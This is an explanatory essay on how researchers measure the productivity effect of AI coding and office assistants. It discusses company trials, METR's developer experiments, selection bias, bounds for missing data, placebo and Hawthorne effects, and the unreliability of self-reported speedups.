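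A 21% cut in time is a speed increase of about 27%, close to the 26% rise in pull requests in the three company trials. The two figures measure different things, though Paradis and colleagues see them as agreeing. Google's is for one coding task, while the other is for weekly output in jobs that include much besides coding. If Google's tools had saved the same 21% on all coding and nothing elsewhere, engineers' total output would have risen by less than 27%.

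### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 companies

Adoption is harder to define when people can use a tool every day, once a month or never. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. For up to six months, each company gave a random selection of participants access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. More than 90% of the workers who got access used it at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another. Some workers in the control group also obtained licences.

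Participants had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average (the intention-to-treat effect). Dillon and colleagues counted people as adopters if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They estimated that it saved compliers, the people who adopted it because they were given access, 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 shows that access raised the share of adopters by about 36 percentage points.

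The 3.6-hour estimate depends on that definition of adoption. If adoption meant using Copilot at least once, the adoption gap would be about 90 points and the saving per complier roughly 1.4 hours. The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that people who used Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks saved no time. If they did save some, the calculation attributes their savings to regular users and exaggerates the benefit of regular use. The 1.3-hour effect of access doesn't depend on how adoption is defined.

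The reduction in time spent on email also does not measure how much more the workers produced. Dillon and colleagues found no clear change in the time workers spent in meetings or the number of documents they completed. The researchers suggest that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to change how a team runs its meetings.

### The customer-support rollout

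*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 human customer-support agents at a software company, which introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest replies to customers' questions. Its makers had trained it partly on chats by the company's best agents.

The company gave agents access in stages but did not randomise the order. Two trainers led every training session and the budget was limited, so agents on the same team got access at different times. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. The researchers compared the change in each agent's output after getting access with the change among agents who didn't yet have it.

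Access to the AI assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from an average of about two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the gain at nearly 14% in a 2023 version of the paper. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more problems per hour, while the best agents barely got faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

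Managers chose which agents to train first, which could have biased the result. Before getting access, the agents who eventually received it solved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Adjusting only for time and location gave an estimated gain of 24%. Comparing each agent with their own earlier output, and allowing for growing experience, reduced the estimate to 15%.

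To deal with any remaining favouritism in how managers gave out access, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the gain using the date the first person on an agent's team got access, instead of the agent's own date. The gain was 0.55 problems an hour, compared with 0.30 in the main analysis, so there is no sign that managers' choices inflated the 15%. The company had also run a small randomised trial with about 50 agents. The researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else who lacked access. They found similar gains, but this comparison loses much of the protection of randomisation.

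### When colleagues affect each other

All of these estimates assume that giving one worker AI doesn't change another worker's output. If it does, statisticians call the effect interference, and it can bias the estimates in either direction.

The measured uplift is too small if the control group benefits from colleagues' AI. This can happen when colleagues share templates, or when a developer with AI fixes a bug that was slowing down the whole team.

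The AI group may instead reduce the control group's output, which makes the uplift look too large. Suppose 20 developers each submit ten pull requests a month and their shared reviewers can approve 200. Half of the developers get AI and submit 12 each, so the reviewers receive 220 requests but can still approve only 200. If they approve the same proportion from each group, the AI group completes 109 and the control group 91. The measured uplift is 20%, but the company still completes 200 pull requests. Giving everyone AI would not raise the total until the company found more reviewers.

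The sales trial in *Selling in the Wild* had a similar problem. When a visitor in one group booked a hotel room, nobody in the other groups could book it. The researchers planned to repeat the analysis without dates when a hotel had sold out. Interference should be a smaller problem in the customer-support study, because agents worked individually and the quality of one agent's work did not directly affect others.

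AI use also seems to spread between colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers had 216% higher odds of trying a coding agent in a given week if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used it. Engineers whose own manager used it had 82% higher odds. The researchers could not tell whether people copied their colleagues or similar people worked near each other. If they copied each other, researchers who randomised individuals would have trouble keeping AI out of the control group.

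Randomising whole teams keeps much of this influence within each group, and it can also reveal benefits that appear only when colleagues have the tool together. The median participant in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial had one close coworker with access, so the trial was poorly suited to finding changes in how teams work. Dillon and colleagues compared people with more and fewer such coworkers and found no significant differences, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average.

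How much precision this costs depends on the size of the teams and on how closely teammates' output rises and falls together. Randomising teams multiplies the variance of the estimate by about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' output. Microsoft randomised 1,130 of its developers in teams that averaged 6.2 people. If ρ were 0.1, the variance would be 1.52 times as large, and those developers would provide about as much information as 743 people randomised individually. In teams of 20, the variance would be 2.9 times as large.

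Teams can still share code and reviewers. Randomising entire divisions would reduce this, but few companies have enough divisions for a precise comparison. Researchers can instead give AI to a quarter of the people in some randomly chosen teams and three quarters of the people in others. They can then compare the output of workers without AI in the two kinds of team to estimate how much colleagues' access affects them.

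### Coding agents

Company trials have lagged behind the tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) reviewed the main productivity studies and noted that all of them examined tools that completed text or answered questions, not agents. No company appears to have published a randomised trial of coding agents since.

The closest evidence is still Microsoft's 2026 rollout, in which engineers chose whether to use an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared adopters with non-adopters, and also compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. However, engineers may use agents most in weeks with many small coding tasks, so the researchers treat this pattern as an association rather than an effect of the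 agents.

A randomised trial would separate the two, but developers may now resist being in a control group even more than Microsoft's did in 2023. A company could instead give everyone access and randomly choose who receives extra training or reminders. The same complier formula would apply. But if most developers already use agents every day, reminders will barely change adoption, and the confidence interval will be very wide. The compliers would also be people who needed encouragement to use agents, whose gains may be quite different from those of the heaviest users.

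## Selection: who joins a trial and which tasks they submit

METR ran a second trial to find out how much newer AI tools had changed its original result, but by late 2025 some open-source developers would not give up AI for half of their tasks, even for pay. The results suggested a modest speedup. However, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data "an unreliable signal" of AI's effect, mainly because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were probably missing from the trial.

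### METR's second trial

The second trial began in August 2025 and followed the same procedure as the first. METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new developers took 4% less. The two estimates are only about one standard error apart, so there is little reason to think that AI helped the returning developers more.

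The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to noise. The original 19% slowdown and the returning developers' 18% time saving are more than two standard errors apart, if we treat the estimates as independent. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, for lower pay and with different tasks, so newer AI tools may not explain the whole change. METR considered the data very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest "material acceleration", although both confidence intervals include zero.

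METR repeated its study with more than three times as many developers, but it was difficult to infer from their results how AI affects the productivity of those who declined to join. Some press coverage exaggerated the refusals. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part.

### How selection lowered the estimate

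METR found that more developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI. If these developers gain more from AI than those who joined, the trial underestimates the average gain across all developers.

People can be keen on AI without being much faster with it. Developers in the first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had actually slowed them down. People may also find working without AI unpleasant. One developer in the second trial compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Still, developers in the first trial could tell to some extent which tasks suited AI, so their expectations probably carry some information about their real gains.

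Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that suit AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 0.95 hours each and the other 30 take 0.3 hours each. All 100 tasks then take 66.5 + 9 = 75.5 hours, so AI saves 24.5% of the time. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks that suit AI, the trial covers 80 tasks. These take 80 hours without AI and 66.5 + 3 = 69.5 hours with it, a saving of only 13%. An analysis of log times, like METR's, would show a saving of 18% for these 80 tasks, compared with 33% for all 100.

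Every coin flip in this example is fair, and 13% is correct for the 80 tasks the developer submitted, but not for the developer's work as a whole. The size of the error depends on how much work is missing and how much more AI would have helped with it. METR's survey result gives neither quantity. A developer who held back one task in 50 counts towards the 30% to 50% just as much as one who held back half.

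Other tasks were randomly assigned but never finished, which researchers call attrition. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Attrition is a more serious problem for the comparison than withholding, because the two groups of tasks may no longer be alike.

Suppose the AI and no-AI groups each have five tasks that would take one hour without AI and five that would take four hours, and AI cuts all these times by 20%. The averages are 2 hours with AI and 2.5 without. If developers abandon two of the long no-AI tasks, the no-AI average falls to 2.125 hours and AI appears to save only 6%. METR's regression compares tasks with similar forecasts, so it would correct for this if developers had predicted which tasks would be long. It can't correct for tasks that developers abandoned because they turned out harder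 than expected. If developers instead skipped short no-AI tasks that didn't seem worth doing, AI would appear to save more than 20%, but METR's participants mostly complained about long ones.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably lowered the estimate further. The task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without requires 18 extra hours by hand, which are worth $1,800 to a developer who values their time at $100 an hour. METR would pay $2,700 for those hours at the old rate but only $900 at the new one, so the developer has a reason to keep the task out of the trial. The lower rate could also have attracted people with more free time, whose gains from AI might be larger or smaller than average. METR believes that rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection and that pay contributed, but it can't separate the two because both changed between the trials.

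METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing minority probably includes the most active users of AI, who matter most when using the trial to judge how fast AI research might speed up. The trial also had problems other than selection, such as timing developers who run several agents at once.

### An attempt to estimate the missing gains

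In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to check whether AI's effect varied as METR's explanation requires. TFD estimated that AI cut time by 6% across the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. We would expect this if developers can partly foresee which tasks suit AI, but TFD gave no confidence intervals, so the gap may be noise.

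The effect of AI seemed to vary more between developers than between tasks. TFD used a model that gave each developer their own AI effect, and the largest estimate for any one developer was a 25% cut in time.

TFD then estimated what the overall figure might be if half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. For tasks, TFD averaged the 6% with 13%, because the two kinds of task differed by seven points, and got 9.5%. For developers, it averaged the top developer's 25% with 32%, also seven points higher, and got 28.5%. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%, and TFD's unrounded inputs gave about 20%.

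TFD warned that this can't truly correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing work, and that the 20% is not a best guess. The calculation is also deliberately biased towards large speedups. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose the one-hour threshold partly because higher thresholds tended to produce bigger differences.

The assumption that half the work is missing is especially generous. It appears to come from the survey figure of 30% to 50%, which is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. But the gains TFD assigned to the missing work may be far too small. Finishing a task in two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, well beyond anything in TFD's calculation. The 20% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit, but it does show that moderate selection could hide a speedup several times larger than the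 one METR measured.

### Bounds on the effect of missing data

Researchers can calculate how far the missing data could move the estimate instead of guessing what those data look like. The most cautious method, developed by the economist Charles Manski, fills in every missing result first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest, and reports the range. This works well for yes-or-no outcomes, but for completion times it gives no upper limit unless the researchers set a maximum time that a task could take.

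David Lee, another economist, proposed a narrower range in 2009 for data that go missing after random assignment. Suppose developers finish all 100 of their AI-allowed tasks but only 80 of their 100 no-AI tasks. The finished no-AI tasks take two hours on average. Of the AI-allowed tasks, 20 take half an hour, 60 take an hour and a half, and 20 take four hours. Their average is 1.8 hours, a raw saving of 10%.

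Lee's method assumes monotonicity, which means that anyone whose result researchers would observe without the treatment would also produce one with it (*Generalized Lee Bounds*, 2020). Here, that means developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. Under this assumption, developers would have abandoned about 20 of the AI-allowed tasks without AI, and these tasks have no counterpart in the no-AI group.

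We don't know which 20 they are, so we remove the most extreme ones in each direction:

| AI-allowed tasks removed | Average of the other 80 | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 hours (all 100 tasks) | 10% less |
| The 20 slowest | 1.25 hours | 37.5% less |
| The 20 fastest | 2.125 hours | 6% more |

Apart from noise, the true effect lies between 37.5% less time and 6% more. This range applies only to tasks that developers would finish with or without AI, which *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) calls "always-responders". It excludes tasks they would finish only with AI, where AI may be most valuable.

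Real trials can produce ranges this wide. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had more missing results in its treatment group than in its control group. On one task the researchers had to trim 29.3% of the control group's results, which turned an estimated gain of 0.77 points into a range from a loss of 1.58 to a gain of 1.90. On another task, an estimated loss of 4.96 points became a range of losses from 3.34 to 7.01, so the treatment still lowered scores. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that researchers often find Lee's bounds too wide to be informative and that the monotonicity assumption is sometimes doubtful.

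For METR's trial, Lee's method could deal with the unfinished tasks, given the number that developers finished in each condition. It can't deal with the tasks they never submitted, because no coin flip ever assigned those and nobody knows how many there were. We can still work out how much they might matter:

true saving = (1 − w) × s + w × m

Here w is the share of all work that is missing (measured in hours without AI), s is the saving in the trial and m is the saving on the missing work. With TFD's 6% for s and a fifth of the work missing, the true saving is 23% if AI would have saved 90% of the time on the missing work. If AI would have doubled the time on that work, the true effect is a 15% slowdown.

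If AI doubled the time a task took, few people would withhold the task to avoid doing it without AI. If we assume that AI helps at least as much with the missing work as with the rest, the range shrinks to between 6% and 23%. If half of the work is missing, the upper end rises to 48%. These ranges also leave out the noise in the 6% estimate. Asking developers what fraction of their working hours they had kept out of the trial would have narrowed the ranges considerably.

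### The opposite bias in observational data

Records of ordinary work include keen AI users and tasks that suit AI, because nobody has to give up AI to be included. However, people choose when to use AI, and they tend to use it for the tasks that suit it.

If the developer with the 100 one-hour tasks uses AI only on the 30 that it cuts to 0.3 hours, a comparison of tasks done with and without AI would show a 70% saving. The developer has actually saved 21 hours out of 100, and would save only 24.5 by using AI on every task. The comparison can also understate the saving if people use AI mainly when they are stuck on something hard.

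Studies that infer AI use from indirect signs, such as configuration files in a project, disagree widely. Of the several that Murphy-Hill and colleagues reviewed, some found no effect, some found large gains that faded within months, and one found up to 40% more merged pull requests. Comparisons between AI tools are also hard to interpret. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* points out that studies of pull requests written by agents don't control for who used which model, so a difference between two agents may be due to their users.

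Researchers can avoid some of this bias by comparing whole firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to compare how output changed as firms adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. The comparison includes all of a firm's work, so developers' choices about which tasks to give to AI can't distort it. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and a firm that is about to expand may adopt it early and would have produced more even without it.

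Surveys have a selection problem too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey of technical workers responded, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

If selection were the only fault in each kind of study, METR's trial would give a lower limit for the effect of AI, and studies of the tasks people choose to do with AI would give an upper limit. These limits are far apart. Transcripts from METR's own staff implied 33% to 92% less time on tasks where they used a coding agent, compared with 4% less for the trial's new developers.

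### Redesigning the trial

METR has proposed several ways to reduce selection, the simplest of which is to pay developers more. Higher pay would attract developers who are willing to work without AI for $150 an hour but not for $50, and it would make them more willing to submit tasks that take a long time by hand. But a 20-hour task at $150 an hour costs $3,000 and provides a single observation. METR also expects trials to get more expensive as AI improves, because the extra effort of working without it will grow. METR doesn't appear to have repeated its trial at the higher rate. Budgets also limit who takes part in studies in other fields. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one researcher reports that a study of AI in legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

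Shorter, more intensive trials might also persuade more people to take part. Someone who won't give up AI for three months may agree to two days, which researchers can supervise closely. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending people restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, and offering an amnesty after the study to those who admit they used AI. But developers in a short trial can more easily withhold tasks that suit AI, by putting them off until the following week. To prevent that, researchers would have to pick tasks from the project's existing list instead of letting developers submit them. METR has not published a trial of this kind.

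METR has tried giving everyone the same task, which removes the choice of tasks. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

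Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse or drop out for lack of it. But the 1.8 therefore measures the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all. In principle, researchers could multiply a series of such comparisons, starting with one between an early model and no AI, but the errors would compound. The 1.8 also comes from a single task whose result a computer can easily measure, and AI may be unusually good at tasks like that.

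Using more tasks would help. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, estimates that testing each new model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research. Each model would need different engineers, because anyone who had seen a task before would do it faster. Even a large set of assigned tasks would not show how much more people get done in their own jobs with AI.

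Randomising developers instead of tasks would lead them to withhold fewer tasks, but it would put off more of the keenest AI users, and others might quit once they learned which group they were in. The estimate would also be much less precise. Suppose developers' average log times differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 57 developers split evenly, the margin of error would be about 26%, even if each developer did unlimited tasks. That is about twice the margin METR obtained for its new developers by randomising tasks. The company trials of Copilot randomised thousands of people this way, but before most developers depended on AI.

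One proposal is to pay people to give up AI at a price they name. So far METR has only asked about this hypothetically. The median respondent to its 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries and because most of the value of faster work goes to employers, not employees. It suggests repeating the question and actually taking AI away from some respondents.

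Researchers could ask each developer for the lowest payment they would accept for a month without AI, and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the developer's price, they get the offered amount and give up AI. Otherwise they keep AI and get nothing. Developers have no reason to lie, because their answer affects whether they make the trade but not how much they are offered. Among developers who named the same price, chance decides who loses AI, so the researchers can estimate AI's effect separately for people who value it a little and people who value it a lot. This would test METR's belief that the people most reluctant to give up AI gain the most from it. Developers who asked for more than the highest possible offer would still never work without AI, but the researchers would know how many there were.

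## Expectations and self-reports

Developers in a trial always know whether they are using a coding agent, whereas patients in a drug trial usually don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A developer's beliefs about AI can change how hard she works, how long she persists with a difficult task and how much she uses the tool. They can also distort her own account of how much AI helped. These effects could occur even if every heavy AI user joined the trial and submitted all their work.

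### How beliefs change behaviour

If people do better with AI because they expect to, this placebo effect raises the estimated uplift. Whether that counts as a bias depends on the question. A company that buys an AI tool also benefits from any confidence the tool gives its staff, at least until the novelty wears off. But someone who wants to know how much a better model would add has to exclude the effect of that confidence, because it doesn't come from the model's abilities.

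The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from being observed. Researchers usually observe both groups in a trial, so the effect biases the estimate only if it affects the groups differently. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 45 minutes with an AI agent, of which the person works for 30 and waits for the agent for 15. AI then cuts the time by 25%. If people who know they are being watched cut their own working time by 10%, the task takes 54 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 42 minutes, because the agent still runs for 15, and the measured saving falls to 22%.

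The control group can also react to not having AI. Some members may work harder to compete with it, which makes the estimated uplift too small. This is called the John Henry effect, after a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill to prove he could beat it. Other members may feel deprived and put in less effort, which makes the estimate too large.

Demand effects arise when participants guess what the researchers want and try to provide it. If they think the researchers hope AI will do well, they may work harder with it or praise it in a survey, which raises the estimate. But they may also use AI more than they normally would, as several developers in METR's first trial said they did. If the extra use wastes time, it lowers the estimate.

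### Experiments with sham AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief by telling people that an AI is helping them when no AI is running. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, did this with online word puzzles. Participants had 45 seconds to unscramble a set of letters.

In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty of the puzzles. They told a second group that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and a third that an AI would detect their stress through a webcam and choose puzzles to match it. In fact, all 255 people in the analysis were given the same 20 puzzles in random order. The groups solved 71%, 71% and 68% of them, and the differences could be due to chance.

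In the second experiment, 75 people each solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with it but did equally well in both conditions. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the sham AI higher.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. In their laboratory, 64 people saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two letters it had been. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the task to their stress. The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI had improved people's performance, and the rest that it had worsened performance and was unreliable.

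Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and some of them had to pass a comprehension test on it. Even those who had to pass the test expected the AI to make them faster.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students do three rounds of a clicking task with an ordinary computer mouse. They told the students that predictive AI would smooth the cursor's movements in one round, and that an AI reading their body signals would guide the cursor in another. The third round had no supposed AI. The AI labels raised expectations but had no clear effect on speed, accuracy, perceived workload or usability ratings. In interviews, participants still described the mouse with predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected the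 deception.

| Task | What people believed | Result with sham AI | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles (second experiment) | They would solve 24.4 of 40 with AI, 21.1 without | 61.2% solved | 60.8% solved |
| Recognising letters | They got 142 of 200 right with AI, 130 without (average of estimates before and after) | 90.1% correct, 604 milliseconds | 89.4% correct, 611 milliseconds |
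| Clicking on targets | Expected performance of about 5.6 out of 7 with AI, 3.6 without | 5.6 bits per second | 5.5 bits per second |

The last row combines speed and accuracy into a single measure, and its small difference could be due to chance.

Only Kloft and colleagues found a measurable improvement in performance, and it was tiny. People responded about 1% faster with the sham AI, while practice helped three times as much, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the experiment. Belief may not have caused the improvement, because only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the gain was no larger among believers. The regression for response times accounted for differences in people's speed but not for differences in how much the sham AI affected them, so it may overstate the certainty of the result.

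The other two experiments don't rule out a modest placebo effect. Kosch and colleagues' published statistics for their second experiment imply a margin of error of about six percentage points, or roughly a tenth of the puzzles people solved.

They also found that people who expected more from the sham AI did better with it, relative to their own results without it (a correlation of 0.28). No AI was running, so the correlation can't reflect a real benefit from AI. But it doesn't prove that belief improved performance, because people made their second forecast after finishing the first set of puzzles, and someone who was getting tired could correctly predict a worse result.

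### The Hawthorne factory

The Hawthorne effect is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. According to the textbook account, workers produced more after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. Nobody had formally analysed the data, and most experts thought the records no longer existed. For *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The records cover three rooms of women who assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire.

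The engineers changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so the first working day after each change was always a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Output also increased in two rooms after they had left the experiment, and it fell in the summer whether or not an experiment had just ended.

Levitt and List found that output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were running than before they began, but this result depended mainly on comparing the one room that continued with the two that stopped. It disappeared when they allowed for other month-to-month changes in each room. They also found that workers responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

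The original data provide only weak evidence for a Hawthorne effect of a few percent. In an AI trial where researchers observe both groups, most of an effect that size would cancel out when the groups are compared.

### How far this applies to paid work

A placebo effect of 1% would make little difference to the 26% rise in pull requests in the company trials of Copilot, or to the 55.8% time saving in the laboratory. A placebo effect also can't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, because those developers expected AI to help, and that expectation would have made them faster with AI.

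People have little room to vary their effort when they identify a letter in about half a second. A developer with a two-hour task can take a break, give up or write more thorough tests, so her beliefs have more ways to influence the result. Professional standards partly limit this influence. All the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial said they submitted only high-quality pull requests. But high standards don't prevent people from working more slowly, particularly if they are paid by the hour.

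The sham experiments also can't reproduce reactions to a real tool. Because the sham AI did nothing, participants couldn't lose time trying to get useful code from it, and they didn't lose a working tool when it was off. These experiments therefore can't measure how much losing agents would lower or raise the effort of developers who use them every day.

### Designs that limit expectation effects

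Researchers can't give developers a sham coding agent, because the developers would immediately notice that it wrote no code. Sham controls are rare even where they are practical. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that compared a working system with a sham one.

Researchers can instead compare two real tools and hide which is which. Both groups then have AI, so they should expect similar help and neither feels deprived. But the result, as in METR's comparison of two Anthropic models, measures only how much better one tool is than the other. Participants who can tell which model is newer may still expect more from it.

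**Hidden outcome measures** make it harder for participants to please the researchers. If developers know that a trial counts pull requests, they can split their work into more of them. To prevent this, a company could tell staff that it is studying how they work without saying which records it will analyse. Participants may still try harder in general, and they still have to consent to the use of their data.

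**Equal incentives** give participants the same reason to work quickly with and without AI. METR's first trial did this by paying a flat hourly wage. A bonus for finishing quickly, paid in both conditions, would make participants' beliefs less likely to affect their effort, but researchers would have to check the quality of the work.

Researchers can measure participants' expectations before random assignment to see whether uplift is larger among those who expect more. Von Felten and colleagues recommend this when a sham control isn't possible. Larger uplift among optimists would be hard to interpret, though, because they may know that their work suits AI. Researchers could separate the effect of expectations from that of such knowledge by giving randomly chosen participants a more sceptical description of the tool. But the negative description in the letter experiment failed to make people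 pessimistic, so a few paragraphs of text may not be enough to change expectations.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

People who say that AI makes them faster are comparing the time they spent with the time they imagine the work would have taken without it. In METR's first trial, developers' reported times closely matched their screen recordings, so their mistake was probably in estimating how long the tasks would have taken without AI. With the measured 19% slowdown, a task that takes 60 minutes without AI takes 71 minutes with it. To believe that AI saved 20% of the time, a developer would have to think that the task would have taken 89 minutes without AI, about 49% longer than it really would have.

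One possible reason is that people mistake easier work for faster work. One of the developers who found that work took less effort with AI told Becker and colleagues that he "didn't really think about some of the problems". But others noticed no difference in effort.

Liking a tool is also a poor guide to the time it saves. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving only 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours yet were neutral or dissatisfied. These engineers distinguished between liking Copilot and saving time with it, but their time savings were also guesses.

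People may also forget the time they spend waiting for AI, especially if they fill it with something else, as one developer in METR's first trial did with Twitter. This would explain little of the developers' mistake about their speed, because waiting took up only about 4% of their time when they could use AI. Leaving it out would reduce the measured slowdown only from 19% to 14%.

Waiting matters much more with agents that run for a long time. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something else during the 40 minutes it runs. If the task takes an hour by hand, she could report a saving of 17% if she counts the 40 minutes, or 83% if she doesn't. Developers in METR's second trial had this difficulty because they often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran.

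People may notice the time AI saves on writing code more than the time they spend checking its work, particularly if they judge AI by how quickly the code appears. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same people twice. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code. The average answer indicated a saving for all of the six development tasks except reviewing. One participant said that AI had increased the time spent assessing whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

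People can also underestimate how much AI helps. In the laboratory experiment where programmers wrote an HTTP server, participants estimated their productivity gain at about 35% on average, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. Copilot had cut the average time by 55.8%. Each participant wrote the server only once, so those with Copilot couldn't compare their time with how long they would have taken without it.

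### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

The median speed multiplier of 3 came from a single question. Three other questions, with medians from 1.4 to 2, asked about the value of respondents' work, which METR considers closer than speed to what matters for AI R&D acceleration. They asked how long respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

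METR expected the value multipliers to be lower, because AI can lead people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very useful. But the answers to two value questions also differed noticeably when they should have been consistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it. The range from 1.4 to 2 therefore partly reflects how METR worded the questions.

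METR discarded ten responses that had many contradictory or impossible answers. About a third of respondents triggered none of METR's warning flags, although some flags were minor, such as skipping a question. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, which suggests that people were not answering at random, though their answers could still be wrong.

METR also examined seven people who had reported a multiplier of at least 10 on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that seemed beyond what agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. METR knew too little about the other two to judge. These seven answers hardly affect the median, but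 they show that self-reports can differ greatly from visible output.

METR's own staff gave lower value multipliers than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, in which developers had badly overestimated their speedup, and may have corrected for the same mistake, or overcorrected. Alternatively, their work may suit AI less well, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

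Only 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented, which would make the medians too high. But METR's staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate, and the staff's lower answers would pull the medians down.

The median respondent was willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which suggests that respondents at least believed the gains they reported. But answers varied widely, and some people named a sum above their entire estimated salary. METR noted in hindsight that it could have asked the same question about the internet or a calendar for comparison.

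### The case for surveys

A trial can't measure the speedup of people who refuse to work without AI, but researchers can at least survey them. Surveys can also cover all of someone's work, including tasks they would never have attempted without AI. They are cheap enough to repeat every few months.

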